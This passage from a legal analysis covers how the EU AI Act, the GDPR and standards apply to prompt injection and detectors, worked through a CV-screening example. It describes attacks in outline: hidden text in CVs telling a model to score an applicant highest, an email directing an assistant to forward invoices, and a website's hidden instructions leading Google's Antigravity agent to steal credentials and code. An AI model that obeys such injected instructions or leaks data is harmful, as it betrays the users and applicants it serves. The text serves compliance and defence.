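- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks
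- model flaws

A hidden instruction in a CV fits the description of an adversarial example fairly well. The applicant has altered an ordinary input, perhaps in a way no human reader would notice, so that the model gives the wrong score. An email that tells an assistant to forward invoices is a harder case, because the model may interpret the text correctly and follow the instruction exactly. This is a mistake only if the model is judged by whose instructions it should have followed. The Act's wording doesn't settle whether that standard applies, but it seems the better one, since the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

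The last two items on the list don't fit exactly either. Forwarding the invoices breaches confidentiality, but Nolte and colleagues use "confidentiality attacks" to mean attempts to extract information about the training data or the model. "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues interpret the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, which could include a model's inability to separate instructions from data.

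One proposed test for whether a vulnerability is AI-specific is whether it would disappear if a program with hand-written rules replaced the model. Suppose a model screens job applications. One applicant hides a sentence telling the model to recommend her, and another hides a long list of keywords from the job advertisement. The sentence would not affect a program that counts keywords, but the list would. So only the sentence exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, though the provider would have to address both tricks under the general duty to resist manipulation.

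Nolte and colleagues read the Act's list of attacks as non-exhaustive, so on their reading the general duty covers prompt injection even if the list does not. Whether prompt injection counts as a listed attack mainly affects which kinds of measures a provider needs. For listed attacks, these include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. A detector provides detection, and also prevention if the application blocks what it flags, but it does nothing about attacks it misses.

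### Agents and the duty to manage risk

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list is "not well-suited to AI agents". It focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. Someone who hijacks an agent may instead have it carry out a plan over time, or combine steps that each look harmless. Their paper describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's AI agent, in which instructions hidden in a website made the agent steal a user's credentials and code.

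The attack on Antigravity began with an input, so the list arguably covers how the attacker got in. The argument is stronger for what happened afterwards. An agent might read a password in one step, encode it in the next and then open a link containing it. Testing a detector on single inputs would not show whether the system can stop that sequence.

Article 9 partly addresses this objection. It requires providers to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After EchoLeak and similar disclosures, prompt injection is a foreseeable risk for an agent that reads outside text. A provider would therefore have to consider the whole sequence, including, for example, whether the agent needs to open links.

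Gardhouse and colleagues accept Article 9 as a partial remedy but point to its limits. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it may not cover unexpected behaviour that emerges in use. The provider also depends on the model's developer to disclose weaknesses. Deployers have few duties, even though their choices of tools and permissions strongly affect what an agent can do.

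Limiting the duty to risks that design can reduce matters less for prompt injection than for most agent failures, because restricting tools and checking destinations are part of the design. The light duties on deployers are a more serious problem. A provider might deliver an agent that can only read mail, and a customer might later let it send mail too. If the instructions forbid this, the customer breaches Article 26, but the provider's tests no longer cover the system in use.

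### Separate duties for the largest models

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including through documented adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. The new dates in the Omnibus concern high-risk systems.

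The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 is largely meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Its security measures, as listed by Gardhouse and colleagues, include access controls, encryption, simulated attacks, and protection against insiders and against a model copying itself to outside computers. Recital 115 of the Act, which explains this duty, also mentions circumvention of safety measures, a threat closer to jailbreaking.

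The Code names four risks that every such developer has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. An injection that makes one company's assistant leak the company's invoices would not usually reach that scale. A recruitment system therefore doesn't comply with Article 15 just because the developer of its model complies with Article 55. The developer may never have included a CV in its adversarial tests, and it can't have tested a detector that the recruitment company added later.

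Article 55 requires "adequate" protection for the largest models, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level. Nolte and colleagues note that the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use the same word in both articles, which makes it less likely that the Act deliberately sets a lower standard for the largest models. They want technical standards to settle the question.

### Standards and guidance

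The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards, including cybersecurity specifications, by 30 April 2025. In September 2026, Schnitzer and colleagues still described them as in progress and at risk of delay. Alternatively, a provider can rely on a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, but only for the AI Act requirements that the certificate covers.

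Even finished standards may not specify how to test a detector. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that calling a system robust means little until someone specifies what has to stay stable, which changes the system must withstand, and how much deterioration is acceptable. They doubt that standards covering all AI systems will supply tests and thresholds for particular uses. They propose adding standards for specific fields and a shared collection of tests that providers can keep updating. Prompt injection tests would need regular updates because any published set of attacks soon becomes another static benchmark.

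ETSI, a third European standards body, has a separate standard for the security of AI systems, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal. The principles include assessing threats, documenting data, models and prompts, testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. An operator could use them as a checklist for deploying a detector, but they don't set a minimum score for it to pass. EN 304 223 isn't one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

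American and British guidance discusses prompt injection more directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2) that treats indirect prompt injection as a separate category. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more general. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) calls it high-level guidance that is not aligned with EU obligations. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns developers that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. This warning is a useful starting point for deciding how much risk remains.

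These sources differ in their legal force:

| Source | Status | Effect on a provider in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Law | Binding, from December 2027 for recruitment systems |
| GDPR | Law | Binding now on anyone who processes personal data |
| Harmonised standards for the AI Act | Standards, unfinished | Voluntary, but create a presumption of compliance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Standard | Voluntary, with no such presumption |
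| Code of Practice | Guidance linked to Article 55 | Voluntary, for developers of general-purpose models |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft guidance | Show how the Commission reads the law |
| NIST and NCSC publications | Guidance from outside the EU | Not binding, but evidence of the state of the art |
| Nolte, Gardhouse and their colleagues | Interpretation | Not binding |

### What the GDPR means for personal-data detectors

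The GDPR's main duties fall on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In recruitment, this is usually the employer, not the company that wrote the software. The software company may be a processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, including data minimisation, the principle that they should process no more personal data than they need. A detector that removes home addresses and phone numbers from a CV before it reaches an outside model would help with this. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational security measures appropriate to the risk, which could include scanning a model's answers for leaked personal data. Neither article requires anyone to use a detector.

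Article 32 also calls for regular testing of whether security measures work, so relying on a detector's published detection rate would not be enough. An employer could plant known names and numbers in a sample of its own documents and count how many the detector misses. If it uses the detector to stop deliberate leaks, the sample should also include disguised names and numbers.

If the GDPR requires an employer to assess a system's impact on data protection, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the employer to base that assessment on the information the system's provider supplied. If the provider reports only one overall detection rate, the employer cannot tell whether the missed items are town names or bank details.

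Redacted text may remain personal data because the GDPR protects anyone who is identifiable, named or not. Its Recital 26 says to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, time and technology required. Lermen and colleagues' experiment showed that language models make identification cheap, which affects that judgement. An employer that has only deleted the names from its interview notes should therefore assume that the GDPR still applies to the notes.

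Replacing names with codes is called pseudonymisation if the names can still be recovered with separate information, such as a key. The GDPR treats it as a safeguard, but the data stays personal for whoever holds the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. Whether it is depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people, and an agent with web search makes that more likely for any text with detailed life histories.

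Agents also make pseudonymisation harder to time. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that it assumes a fixed set of data that someone can process before use, whereas an agent may take in new personal data while it works. Running a detector on each document as the agent retrieves it would reduce this problem, but only for the personal data the detector finds.

### A recruitment system that reads CVs

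Suppose a software company sells a system that extracts the text of CVs, scores each applicant and gives a recruiter a shortlist. The system uses another company's language model and a prompt injection detector that anyone can download. Some applicants hide text in their CVs that tells the model to give them the highest score.

This system is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain that the software company remains responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the model. Working with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and an annex on documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers of such systems.

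In the table, the left column is law and the right column is an interpretation of what the law could mean for hidden instructions.

| Duty in the AI Act | What the provider could do |
|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Consider both honest applicants who lose their place to a manipulated score and those whom the detector wrongly flags |
| Document the system (Article 11) | Record the versions of the model and detector, the threshold, and the access and number of tries that test attackers had |
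| Keep logs (Article 12) | Store the extracted text, the detector's score and the applicant's ranking |
| Inform deployers (Article 13) | Report missed attacks and false alarms separately, for each language and file type |
| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | Show recruiters the suspicious passage and let them overrule the detector and the ranking |
| Resist manipulation (Article 15) | Attack the whole system, and limit what a missed instruction can achieve |

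False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. If 20 of 1,000 applicants hide instructions in their CVs, a detector that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of honest CVs will flag 18 manipulated CVs and about ten honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong. Some might be security engineers whose CVs mention prompt injection because they work on it. Automatically rejecting all flagged applicants would be unfair to the honest ones, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

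Error rates may also differ between groups of applicants. Nolte and colleagues read the documentation rules as requiring providers to measure accuracy separately for each group on which they intend the system to be used. A detector trained mostly on English attacks might miss Hungarian instructions or flag harmless Hungarian phrases. An average over all CVs would hide these errors if most were in English.

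Nolte and colleagues also argue that a provider has to assess each component and then combine the results. The combination needs its own test, because a detector's miss rate doesn't show how the shortlist changes. The provider could take CVs that don't make the shortlist, add hidden instructions, and count how many are then shortlisted. The provider would then have defined precisely what has to stay stable (the shortlist) and against what (hidden instructions), as Tamponi and colleagues recommend.

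The provider should give its test attackers the same opportunities that real applicants would have. An applicant typically sees no scores and hears only weeks later whether the employer wants an interview, so learning from failed attempts is slow. But in this example anyone can download the detector and practise on it, and applicants can share a text that works. The provider would therefore need one test in which attackers get a few attempts without feedback, and another in which they revise their CVs against a copy of the detector.

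Software that extracts text from a PDF may include words that a reader can't see, such as white text on a white page. The provider could compare the extracted text with the visible page and discard any words that aren't visible. This would remove hidden instructions however politely applicants had worded them, so the detector would only need to catch visible ones.

Monitoring has to continue after the sale, because a new version of the language model may follow instructions that the old one ignored. Punzi and colleagues recommend version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual output. The developer of a closed model may tell the provider little about the changes, since the Act entitles providers to only high-level documentation and developers can protect trade secrets. Article 25(4) requires written agreements that give providers the information they need, but it exempts suppliers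 that publish components other than general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence. A provider using an open-source detector may therefore have to do all the testing itself.

Providers also have to report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) links this duty to attacks, because an attack can have the consequences that make an incident serious. An attack that got one applicant onto a shortlist probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, but one that led the system to reject a whole group of applicants might, if it breached their fundamental rights.

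Article 15 doesn't forbid a provider from relying on a static benchmark and, unlike Article 55, doesn't mention adversarial testing. Buscemi and colleagues include red teaming in their list of checks for Article 15, but they check whether it was done, not how hard the testers tried. They also recommend checking that confidence scores match performance, but if attacks are rare, a detector can pass that check while missing every attack.

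A score on a fixed set of attacks would probably still not be enough on its own to meet the Act's requirements. Article 15 requires resistance to people trying to manipulate the system, which a fixed list of old attacks doesn't measure. Article 9 requires continuous review, and the state of the art now includes several studies in which detectors did well on fixed attacks and badly against adaptive ones. No court can have tested this interpretation yet, because the duties for recruitment systems don't apply until December 2027.

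A weak test could also go unnoticed for some time. Schnitzer and colleagues divided the rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements and found that most concern processes and documents, while only a minority address risks specific to AI. A provider could therefore complete much of the paperwork without attacking its own system. Providers of recruitment systems also assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the system before it goes on sale, so an authority investigating a complaint may be the first outsider to ask how the detector performs against adaptive attackers.
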